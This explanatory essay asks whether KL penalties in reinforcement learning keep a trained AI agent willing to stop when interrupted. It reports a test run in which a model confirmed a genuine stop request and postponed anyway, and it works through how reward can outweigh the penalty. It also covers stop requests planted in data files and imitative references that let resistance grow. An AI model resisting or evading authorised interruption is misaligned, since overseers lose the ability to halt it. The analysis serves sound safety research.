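# Does keeping a trained policy close to a reference policy preserve its deference to interruption?

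## Interruption, reference policies and the KL penalty

Developers usually train an AI agent in stages. An early stage produces a model that writes fluently and follows instructions. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for results. Training for reward can make the model drift into strange behaviour, so many developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from the earlier version. They usually measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the deduction is called a KL penalty. Such a penalty might preserve many of the earlier model's habits, including stopping when someone with the authority to stop it says so, which matters a good deal for safety.

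Suppose a coding agent has found a faulty function and edited two files to fix it, but has not yet run the tests, when its operator tells it to stop immediately. The earlier model would stop nearly every time in this position. Since then, the developer has trained the agent on thousands of coding tasks, rewarding it when the tests pass, and stopping now would leave the tests failing. The developer applied a KL penalty throughout this training. Does the trained agent still stop?

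### What counts as deference

Here, an interruption is an authorised instruction or signal to stop, pause or shut down before a task is complete. Deference to interruption means stopping when such a signal comes, without delaying, evading or preventing it.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, give a good idea of what this looks like in practice. They cut off recorded coding sessions at some point, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next. Some of their requests are bare ("Stop now, please."). Others come with a reason: production is down and needs the computing resources, or the team has cancelled the task, or the agent has used 95% of its token budget. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's cryptographic signature. A model that simply carries on issuing commands fails the test just as surely as one that refuses. In one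 run the model Kimi K3 checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine, and postponed anyway, on the ground that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". That is an understandable reason, and still a failure of deference. (The label for postponing in these tests is DEFER, which is close to the opposite of deference in the present sense.)

The word "authorised" also matters, because an agent should not obey every stop request it reads. Biyani and colleagues also planted stop requests in data files and query results that the agent reads as it works. Stopping for these is a mistake, since it would let anyone who can edit a file halt the agent. Who has the authority to stop a system is partly a legal question. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*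 that such requirements rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state. The question about KL penalties is whether the agent yields when the request is genuine and the agent can tell that it is.

An agent can defer to interruption without wanting to be shut down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, showed why the two differ. They modelled an agent with one payoff for doing its job and another for shutting down once someone presses a button. If the shutdown payoff is too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly on purpose. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning, accordingly aims for agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". Some later work does allow agents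 to seek shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building systems that want to shut down, and argues that the danger of manipulation is not so serious. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage such a request.

A model can defer to interruption and still refuse some orders. For example, it could refuse to write malware but halt as soon as its operator asks. *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of the constitution that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that supporting oversight is not "blind obedience", but that it does rule out actively undermining properly sanctioned people who tell the model to stop.

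Corrigibility is broader than deference. Soares and colleagues describe a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. Thorstad separates tolerating shutdown from the other conditions, and the same distinction is useful here. Deference covers only stopping and whatever honesty that requires, so an agent could defer perfectly without ever repairing a broken stop button.

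Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a chatbot that is rewarded for keeping people talking and might steer every conversation so that nobody ever asks it to shut down. It never disobeys a request because it never receives one, and Carey and Everitt call this obedience on distribution. Their stronger notion, obedience, requires the agent to shut down with probability 1 if an outside intervention makes the request occur, whether or not the agent's own conduct would have led to one. Inserting a stop request into a recorded session, as Biyani and colleagues do, is a practical way to approximate the stronger test. It still would not catch the steering, which violates deference by preventing the interruption.

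### Policies, rewards and references

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, including the output of any tools, and the action is what the model writes next. This is why an agent's response to an interruption is a matter of probability: the same model with the same history may stop on ninety-nine runs and carry on in the hundredth. (In an older line of work on "safely interruptible" agents, which *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends, the interruption replaces the agent's policy outright. A message to a language model leaves the policy in charge of the reply.)

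A reward is a number that scores the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a learned model of what people prefer, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives the simplest example, a reward of 1 if the model's extracted answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The coding agent's reward likewise depends only on whether the tests pass, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that failed from one that obeyed an order to stop.

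The reference policy is a fixed earlier policy that training penalises the model for moving away from. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Some methods instead update the reference during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), for example, uses a slowly updated average of the model being trained. Unlike a fixed reference, this average could lose its deference along with the model.

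*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference policy as encoding fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable. "Stop" is an instruction, so it is plausible that the reference also encodes stopping on command. But a reference is a trained model with its own flaws. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from a trusted policy, which is the behaviour the designers actually rely on, such as that of careful humans. Often the reference only predicts what the trusted policy would do.

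### KL divergence and its direction

Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the reference. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: for each response, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the trained policy than under the reference, then average over the trained policy's own responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero.

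Each response to an interruption can be classified as either stopping or resisting. The table gives the divergence in both directions for three changes in how often the agent resists.

| Reference resists | Trained policy resists | KL(π‖π₀), in nats | KL(π₀‖π), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 100% | 4.61 | infinite |
| 0% | 1% | infinite | 0.01 |

The two directions give very different values, and the bottom row shows why the choice matters for safety. If the reference never resists, a penalty on KL(π‖π₀) rules out a trained policy that resists even one interruption in a hundred, while a penalty on the other direction barely increases. KL penalties normally use KL(π‖π₀), known as the reverse KL. Cohen and colleagues regard it as the "safety-conscious" choice because it is sensitive to small probabilities that other measures of distance miss. Raising an action's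 probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL(π‖π₀) of 0.082 nats. Raising it from 50% to 51%, also an increase of about one percentage point, gives only 0.0002 nats.

The middle row is less reassuring, because a trained policy that always resists, where the reference deferred 99% of the time, has a reverse KL of just 4.61 nats, the logarithm of 100. The reverse KL penalises a policy for the behaviour it adopts, according to how rare that behaviour was under the reference, and not for dropping the old behaviour as such. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a version of this in reasoning models, where training can collapse a model onto a few "shortcut" patterns without a high penalty, provided the reference already contained them.

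Real agents have far more than two possible responses, but the two-bin figure is still a minimum. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits responses into correct and incorrect and shows that the full divergence equals the two-bin divergence plus terms for changes within each bin. Those terms are never negative, and the identity holds for any split into two bins. So if how often an agent resists on a given prompt changes, the full divergence is at least the value in the table.

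In practice, developers estimate the KL penalty by sampling responses from the trained policy, scoring them under both the trained and reference policies, and taking the difference in log-probability, instead of summing over all responses. The penalty therefore depends on the situations that occur in training. If no training session contains a stop request, the penalty doesn't measure how the agent's response to one has changed.

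### The penalised objective and its solution

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

with the divergence averaged over training prompts. The coefficient β is a price. At β = 0.1, each nat of divergence costs a tenth of a unit of reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens at a price of zero: the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over the responses that tie for highest, and the model loses its variety. Lambert gives a related motive, which is that models pushed too hard towards a learned reward start to produce repeated text, random changes of language and other nonsense. So the penalty's ordinary job is to keep models coherent. If it protects deference, it does so as a side effect.

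For this objective there is an exact solution. Divide the objective by −β, so that maximising becomes minimising, and collect the terms. What remains is the divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a constant that training cannot change. A divergence is smallest, namely zero, when the two distributions match, so the best policy is that distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

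Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by Z. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls the resulting distribution the "reward-tilted reference". Korbak and colleagues interpret the calculation as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as evidence.

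The tilt can be strong, as an example without interruption shows. Suppose the reference policy fixes a bug 10% of the time, and a fix earns a reward of 1 while a failure earns 0. The best policy then fixes the bug 23% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. Responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as under the reference, and a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however large its reward.

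The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the best policy for a penalty on KL(π₀‖π). The multiplier is no longer exponential but is β divided by the gap between the response's reward and a constant slightly above the highest reward. In the bug example at β = 0.1, this policy leaves about 9% of the probability on failing, compared with 0.04% under the usual penalty. The KL(π₀‖π) penalty preserves more of the reference policy's behaviour, useful or not, but penalises rare new behaviour much less, as the table shows.

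Soares and colleagues distrusted penalties as a way to make agents corrigible. They worried that an agent explicitly penalised for deception or for blocking the shutdown button would search for exotic misbehaviour that the definition of "deception" failed to cover. A KL penalty avoids part of this problem because it penalises anything the reference policy seldom did, rather than a list of forbidden acts. But it doesn't meet their deeper objection, which was that systems should have no incentive to resist in the first place. A KL penalty leaves the incentive unchanged and penalises acting on it.

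### A penalty is not a budget

A KL penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each nat of divergence from the reference policy, but it doesn't limit the total divergence. A KL budget does, however much reward the policy could gain by exceeding it. Cohen and colleagues analyse such a budget over an agent's whole remaining lifetime of actions.

For a fixed reward, a KL penalty and a KL budget can lead to the same policy, because a suitable β will produce any given amount of divergence. But if every reward is multiplied by ten and β stays the same, the policy will generally move further from the reference, because the same divergence now yields more reward. A budget would still cap the divergence. However, it limits only the total, not which behaviors change. If the reference resists interruption 1% of the time on some prompt, a budget of one nat on that prompt is enough to raise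 the rate to about 36%.

In practice, training has used intermediate approaches. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2% per step, raising it when divergence was above the target and lowering it when divergence was below. Later work returned to a small fixed β, and several recent recipes for training tool-using agents omit the penalty.

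### The question, stated exactly

Let ε be the probability that the reference policy resists a given interruption. It is small, but we shouldn't assume it is zero, because none of the seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested complied in every scenario. Let ε′ be the probability that the policy resists the same interruption after optimisation. We want to know how large ε′ is.

Under idealised conditions the exact solution answers at once. Suppose that every way of resisting earns the same reward, that every way of stopping earns the same reward, and that resisting earns Δ more. Then

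ε′/(1 − ε′) = ε/(1 − ε) · exp(Δ/β).

Optimisation multiplies the odds of resistance by exp(Δ/β). The odds stay the same if resisting earns no extra reward, and fall if stopping earns more. People accept the formula but disagree about how small ε is, how large Δ is relative to β, and whether the formula describes an agent facing a stop request that did not appear in its training.

One view is that the penalty preserves deference, because when the reference policy almost never resists interruption, resisting incurs such a large penalty that the trained policy will almost never resist either. An opposing view is that deference erodes despite the penalty, either because the reference only imitates careful people and gives too much probability to things they would never do, or because the reward for finishing the task exceeds the penalty for departing from the reference. A third view is that deference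 is too important to leave to a side effect of the penalty, so developers have to include interruptions in training and reward the agent for stopping.

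## The case that the penalty preserves deference

The argument that the penalty preserves deference doesn't depend on any assumption about what the agent wants. Training with a KL penalty re-weights responses that the reference policy already gives, and the exact solution shows by how much. If the reference nearly always stops when told, resisting starts with a very low probability and becomes likely only if it earns a much higher reward than stopping. A developer with a well-behaved reference and a large enough penalty coefficient β would then get deference without training for it.

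How good this argument is depends on how tiny the share is. The limiting case, a share of zero, is the cleanest.

### What the reference never does

Suppose the reference policy assigns a probability of exactly zero to some way of resisting interruption. Any policy that assigns it a positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from the reference, so every policy at a finite divergence must also assign it zero.

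This guarantee holds for any finite reward for resisting, however large, and any positive β, however small. A KL budget gives the same guarantee as a penalty. Training doesn't have to find the best policy, because the guarantee covers every policy at a finite divergence from the reference.

However, language models almost never give anything a probability of exactly zero. They turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that this function gives every token a positive probability, and therefore every finite response that the generation rules permit. A developer can create true zeros by changing the rules, for instance with software that blocks every command after a stop signal. But then the software stops the agent, so the KL argument is unnecessary.

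Testing also can't establish that the reference policy's chance of resisting is zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails at something in all of 8,192 independent attempts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it succeeds less than about 0.037% of the time. Their calculation was for mathematics problems, but the same statistics apply to stop requests. A reference policy that stopped in all 8,192 trials might still resist once in 2,700.

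A looser version of the argument is more useful. Reinforcement learning may seldom make a behavior common if the reference policy showed it too rarely for anyone to notice. *The Invisible Leash* offers fairly encouraging evidence for this. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. In six comparisons, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, questions that only the trained model solved made up at most about 2% of all the questions it solved. One trained model solved 48 questions that it had not solved before training, but no longer solved 175 that it had. Training mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

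Even behaviour that appears only now and then is a worry for deference, because training can make it much more common. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%. Resisting a stop request is also easier than discovering a difficult proof, because the agent is already working when the request arrives and only has to carry on.

### What the reference does rarely

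So the argument has to cope with a reference that resists with some small probability ε. The odds rule from the previous section covers this case, with Δ again the extra reward for resisting. It follows from the exact solution, because dividing the probability of resisting by the probability of stopping cancels the constant Z. In logarithms it reads

ln( ε′/(1 − ε′) ) = ln( ε/(1 − ε) ) + Δ/β.

The log-odds of resisting after training equal the reference's log-odds plus 1/β times the reward gained by resisting. Wu and colleagues derive the same rule for rewards of 0 or 1, though their β is the inverse of the one here. The table shows the results for a gain of 1, which the coding agent gets if carrying on makes the tests pass and stopping leaves them failing.

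| Reference resists | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 7.0% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

With a reference that resists one time in a thousand, the trained policy resists about 0.7% of the time at β = 0.5, which many people would call preserved deference. At β = 0.1 it resists about 96% of the time. Few values of β give a rate in between, because β is inside an exponential. Resistance reaches 50% when the gain is about 6.9 times β (6.9 is roughly the natural logarithm of 1,000). If the reference resists a thousand times less often, the gain needed to reach 50% rises by another 6.9β.

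Defenders of the penalty can still take a good deal from this rule. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, the gain can't exceed 1, so a developer can work out in advance how reliable the reference has to be. To keep resistance below 1% after training, the reference may resist at most about once in 730 interruptions at β = 0.5, and about once in 2.2 million at β = 0.1. Without a limit on the reward there may be no such figure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can collect enormous reward at almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference. They note that a bounded reward prevents this. (A gain of 1 is also only the simplest case. If the gain grows with the amount of work left, the rule becomes much less comforting, and the case that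 reward can outweigh the penalty starts from there.)

Repeating the stop request also helps. Suppose the operator always sends two requests, the reference resists each independently with probability 0.001, and the agent earns its reward only by resisting both. The reference resists both one time in a million, so at β = 0.1 the trained policy does so 2.2% of the time, compared with 96% for a single request. With three requests, the figure falls to about 0.002%. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A model that has just ignored one request may well be more likely to ignore the next, in which case repetition helps less.

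At low β, the reference must be reliable, which is hard to confirm by testing. The reference that stopped in all 8,192 trials might still resist 0.037% of the time. If it does, a policy trained from it at β = 0.1 and a gain of 1 could resist 89% of the time.

The formula also underestimates resistance if we use the average gain from resisting when some ways of resisting work better than others. Suppose 60% of the reference's attempts to carry on end with the tests passing. If success is down to luck, the expected gain is 0.6, and a reference with ε = 0.001 yields 29% resistance at β = 0.1. If success depends on what the agent writes, training can favour the attempts that work, and resistance reaches 93%.

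### How much resistance a small divergence allows

The gain is often unknown, so a developer might instead measure how far the trained policy has moved from the reference at the interruption, and ask how much resistance a shift of that size could include.

The two-outcome divergence can't exceed the measured one. Suppose the reference resists 0.1% of the time and the measured KL(π‖π₀) is 0.1 nats. Solving

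ε′ ln(ε′/0.001) + (1 − ε′) ln((1 − ε′)/0.999) = 0.1

for the larger value of ε′ gives about 3.7%. The trained policy can't resist more often than that, whatever its reward was and however strange its training.

Pinsker's inequality is better known but gives a much weaker bound here. It limits the change in any event's probability to the square root of half the divergence, which allows resistance of about 22%. This limit is the same however rare the event was under the reference policy, while the argument for the penalty depends entirely on resistance being rare there. The exact bound is therefore the better choice for this argument.

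Neither bound survives a large divergence. At 6.9 nats the exact bound permits a policy that always resists.

According to an approximation in Kwa and colleagues, moving a small fraction α of the probability onto a response that had a much smaller probability p adds about α ln(α/p) nats of KL divergence. In one of their examples, a policy produces a particular string of tokens 1% of the time, though a chat model would essentially never write it (its log-probability is about −1,340). This adds more than 13 nats, while raising resistance from 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.014. Limiting KL divergence is therefore very good at keeping a model away from gibberish, but less good at keeping it away from something the reference does once in a thousand times. A small divergence can rule out frequent resistance and still allow occasional resistance.

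This argument requires measuring the divergence at interruptions specifically. An average of 0.1 nats over all training prompts could include 10 nats at each interruption if interruptions made up 1% of the prompts.

### Limiting each response separately

KL divergence leaves this much room because it is an average, so a policy can match the reference almost everywhere and use its entire allowance to resist interruption. An older proposal limits each action separately. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them, which makes the agent a compromise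 between a human and a maximiser.

A quantilizer never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, and this is the property that matters for deference. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states it as a short lemma. Suppose the base distribution is the reference policy, which resists interruption with probability ε = 0.001, and q = 0.01. In the worst case, every way of resisting scores higher than every way of stopping. The top 1% of the distribution then contains all the resisting responses, which make up 0.1%, and stopping responses fill the other 0.9%. A random pick from that top 1% resists 10% of the time. The resistance rate can't go higher than that, however badly the designers chose the utility function.

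A quantilizer that keeps only the top 1% is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, from the reference. A KL budget of the same size would allow about 75% resistance, because the policy could put nearly all of that distance into one kind of behaviour.

When the reward runs from 0 to 1, a KL penalty does better than a bare budget in this respect, because the best policy makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference does. A β of about 0.22 therefore gives roughly the same protection as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, while a β of 0.1 is equivalent to a q of one in 22,000. The quantilizer's advantage is that its limit holds for any reward, including one whose scale the developers misjudged.

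As MIRI states Taylor's main result, relying on a quantilizer leads to at most 1/q times as much loss, on average, as relying on the base distribution. Carey adds that no other strategy has a better guarantee for a designer who can rule out very large hidden benefits but not very large hidden losses. Carey's experiments gave more mixed results. In three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, quantilizers always got higher true scores than agents that simply maximised the reward. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one task, which involved a hopping robot.

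Quantilizers also have two weaknesses that matter for interruption. According to MIRI's announcement, they behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the choice of base distribution. If the chance of resisting each interruption is limited to 10%, the chance of resisting at least one of twenty interruptions can still be 88%.

Best-of-N sampling is an easy way to build something close to a quantilizer with a language model. The model writes N responses, and the system uses the one with the highest reward. If the reference policy resists interruption in 0.1% of its responses, the chance that at least one of a hundred responses resists is 9.5%, so the selected response resists at most 9.5% of the time. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found that best-of-N comes close to the highest reward that any method could reach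 at a given KL divergence, while three common training methods fell well short. The drawback is that each answer requires generating a hundred responses.

### Drift as a covariance

The argument so far assumes a gain from resisting interruption. But in much training the reward is unrelated to safety, and safe behaviour might then survive even with a weak penalty. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) developed this idea for RLVR in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*.

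They group a model's possible responses to a prompt into "token paths", or patterns of generation, and assume that each path has a fixed probability g of succeeding at the task and a fixed probability s of being safe. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probability of each path by w = exp(g/β) and normalises. It follows that

change in average safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where both the covariance and the average are taken over the reference policy's paths. If the paths that succeed tend to be the unsafe ones, the covariance is negative and safety falls. Cho and colleagues present the result as an upper limit on the size of the drift, but their proof establishes an exact equality.

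Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an equivalent formula for any second quantity, without grouping responses into paths, and point out that it needs only samples from the model before training. In principle, a developer could collect the reference's replies to stop requests, score each for reward and deference, and predict the drift before any reinforcement learning. This is difficult at ε = 0.001 because a thousand samples contain only one resisting reply on average, and at β = 0.1 nearly the whole prediction depends on whether the samples include one.

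If safety and success are statistically independent under the reference policy, the covariance and the drift are both zero. Cho and colleagues think that well-designed verifiable rewards come close to this, for example when they are zero outside the intended task. Suppose a model trains on mathematics and someone asks it for hate speech. No reply to that request contains a correct answer, so every reply gets a reward of 0, and a constant has zero covariance with anything. The result holds at any positive β, so the penalty doesn't have to be strong if the reward never conflicts with safety.

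For cases where independence fails, they offer a worst-case bound. The drift is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the reference, which averages the squared relative change in each path's probability. This bound is very loose for rare behaviour. In the two-action example with ε = 0.001 and a gain of 1, deference falls by 0.6 percentage points at β = 0.5, while the bound allows a drift of 20 points. At β = 0.1 the bound allows about 3,000 points, although no probability can change by more than 100.

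Most of the slack comes from one step in the proof, where Cho and colleagues replace the average squared safety score with its maximum of 1. If the score measures resistance instead of safety, that average is ε. Keeping ε in the bound lowers the figure at β = 0.5 to 0.6 points, almost exactly the true value. At β = 0.1, the improved bound is about 96 points, which is also right.

### Stop requests and the independence premise

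The independence assumption is reasonable for hate speech and mathematics, but poor for an agent that someone interrupts during a scored task.

For the coding agent, success and deference are close to opposites. If carrying on always works, the covariance formula gives the same result as the two-action rule, with deference falling by 0.6 points at β = 0.5 and 96 points at β = 0.1. The hate speech example differs because refusing to write hate speech doesn't reduce the model's reward in mathematics, whereas the coding agent loses the reward for its task when it obeys a stop request.

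The premise holds for some interruptions. The agent may have already finished, so that the tests pass whether or not it stops, or the request may arrive in an ordinary conversation with nothing to score. Developers could also make reward independent of whether the agent stops by discarding every training session that contains a stop request. They would have to do this regardless of how the agent responded, because if they discarded only the sessions in which it stopped, it would still be rewarded for resisting and passing the tests.

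Interruption is one of many situations in which the reward can conflict with the context. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a way to generate such conflicts at scale to study how models learn to take shortcuts. Its tasks are designed so that a verifiable reward conflicts with limits set by the context, which means the independence premise doesn't hold for them.

If independence holds, deference survives and the penalty is hardly necessary. Otherwise, whether it survives again depends on ε, the gain and β.

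### What happened to safety in RLVR experiments

Cho and colleagues also tested their prediction on eight models from the Qwen2.5 family, six trained with RLVR and two with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They compared each model with the one it had started from. Every model answered five sets of harmful prompts, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1), while SFT raised it by 24.75 points. This difference supports the idea that reinforcement learning on a narrow, checkable reward leaves other behaviour mostly unchanged.

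The average hides a good deal, however. These are the rates of harmful answers on BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets, with 1,000 prompts:

| Starting model | RLVR task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics (GRPO algorithm) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
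| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |

Four of the six models became more harmful on this set. Both large falls in the rate of harmful answers were in models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most of these prompts harmfully before training and so had few guardrails to preserve. The 32B model was the safest before training, which makes it the most like a deferential reference, and its rate rose by more than half. The standard errors are about one percentage point, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model's rate changed by no more than 2.5 points on each of the other four sets, and the two SFT models trained from the same starting model reached 27.5% and 50.3% on BeaverTails.

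The KL penalty also probably does not explain the good average. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for the 7B models they trained themselves and to 0.001 for the 32B model. At β = 0.001, a gain of 0.01 in expected reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000. A penalty this weak could hardly have suppressed any behaviour that raised the reward. Near-independence is a better explanation, and stopping training early may also have helped.

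Some of these models also improved very little during training. The 32B model went from 81.6% to 82.2% on 500 competition mathematics problems, while one of the SFT models reached 93.2%. A model that barely improves on the rewarded task has less opportunity to change in other ways, so part of the gap between RLVR and SFT may come from how much each model learned.

Reinforcement learning loses its advantage when the reward favours harm. *Bait* (2026), a paper on harmful training of agents, found that reinforcement learning then damages safety more than SFT on harmful examples does, and reports that several recent studies agree. Rewarding an agent for ignoring stop requests also trains directly against a safe behaviour, although the reward isn't designed to cause harm.

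### Forgetting and closeness

A fairer comparison would match the models on how much they learned. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made this comparison for old skills in general. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, using dozens of settings for both reinforcement learning and SFT. They then compared runs that performed equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them.

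The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, best predicted the forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. These figures are for KL(π₀‖π). The reverse direction, which penalties normally use, accounted for 93% in the small experiment.

That experiment also shows that closeness to the original network matters more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to label images of digits as even or odd, and accepted any even digit as the label for an even image, so there were many perfect solutions. They then calculated which perfect solution was closest to the original network and trained the network on it with SFT. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

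None of the reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the reference policy without one, because it learns from responses that the model already produces. This supports the case discussed here, since it suggests that an agent might keep many of its earlier behaviors even under a weak penalty or none.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but a larger KL divergence didn't always mean more forgetting, and the correlation between the two was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Both papers measured capabilities. The benchmark in *RL's Razor* closest to deference tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, but no model was told to stop.

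A model can forget how to do something or learn that doing it doesn't earn reward, and the second possibility is the threat to deference. On this threat, the theory in *RL's Razor* is less reassuring than the experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under simplifying conditions, that this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the policy closest to the original among all those that earn full reward. If an agent can earn full reward and still stop when told, the closest full-reward policy will probably stop. But if training includes an interruption after which only carrying on earns the reward, every full-reward policy resists that interruption, including the closest one.

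## The case that an imitative reference leaves deference unprotected

The reference policy's chance of resisting interruption, ε, depends on where the reference came from. Cohen and colleagues argue that when the reference only imitates careful people, a trained policy can stay close to it and still act in ways those people never would. The weakness is greatest in situations nobody has met before, which will include some interruptions.

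### Close to the copy, far from the original

Cohen and colleagues do not object to a KL limit when the reference is the trusted policy itself, because a small divergence then keeps outcomes that are very unlikely under that policy unlikely. The trusted people only have to be reliable about the outcome that worries the designers. For example, programmers who write mediocre code but always stop when told would qualify.

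Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of outcomes, protects deference less well than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that if designers cap total variation distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise expected reward, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. Suppose the trusted people never resist interruption and the cap is 0.1. The policy can then resist 10% of the time, and it will if resisting earns the most expected reward. Any finite limit on KL(π‖π₀) would rule out resisting.

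A problem arises when the reference is an imitation of the trusted policy rather than the trusted policy itself. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a trusted coin that always lands tails. An imitator that has watched a limited number of tosses predicts heads 1% of the time. The imitation is good, since KL(trusted‖imitation) is only 0.01 nats. If the trained policy copies the imitation exactly, its divergence from the imitation is zero, but its divergence from the trusted coin is infinite, because it sometimes produces heads and the trusted coin never does. The same is true of any imperfect imitation, however good. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which ensures for ordinary distances that if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.

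The two stages of training use KL divergence in opposite directions. Learning to predict people reduces KL(trusted‖imitation), which barely penalises an imitator for assigning 1% probability to an action those people never took. The later penalty measures KL(trained‖imitation), so it is calculated as if they took that action 1% of the time.

The problem remains even if the trusted people's probability of resisting interruption is tiny rather than exactly zero, although the divergence is then finite. Suppose they resist one time in a billion and the imitation resists one time in a hundred. A policy that resists half the time is 9.7 nats from the trusted people but only 1.6 nats from the imitation. With a gain of 1 from resisting and β = 0.1, the two-action rule gives about 0.002% resistance if the reference is the trusted people, and 99.6% if it is the imitation.

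### What an imitator can't rule out

More training would presumably make an imitator that resists interruption 1% of the time more accurate, but the paper's main theorem limits this improvement, at least for an idealised imitator in an unprecedented situation.

The imitator is a Bayesian predictor. It starts with an enormous collection of computer programs, each a candidate model of how the trusted people choose their actions. Each program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of length, so short programs count for more. This formal version of Occam's razor is called Solomonoff induction. As the imitator observes the trusted people, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted their actions well. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

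Now suppose something happens for the first time, and call this event E. Take any program in the collection, for example one that describes the trusted people perfectly. The collection also contains a twin of this program. The twin makes exactly the same predictions until E happens, and from then on it predicts the actions of a policy that collects nearly the maximum reward. The twin is longer, because it has to include

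- a description of E,
- a description of the reward,
- a number that fixes how much reward is enough, and
- some standard code that searches for a plan.

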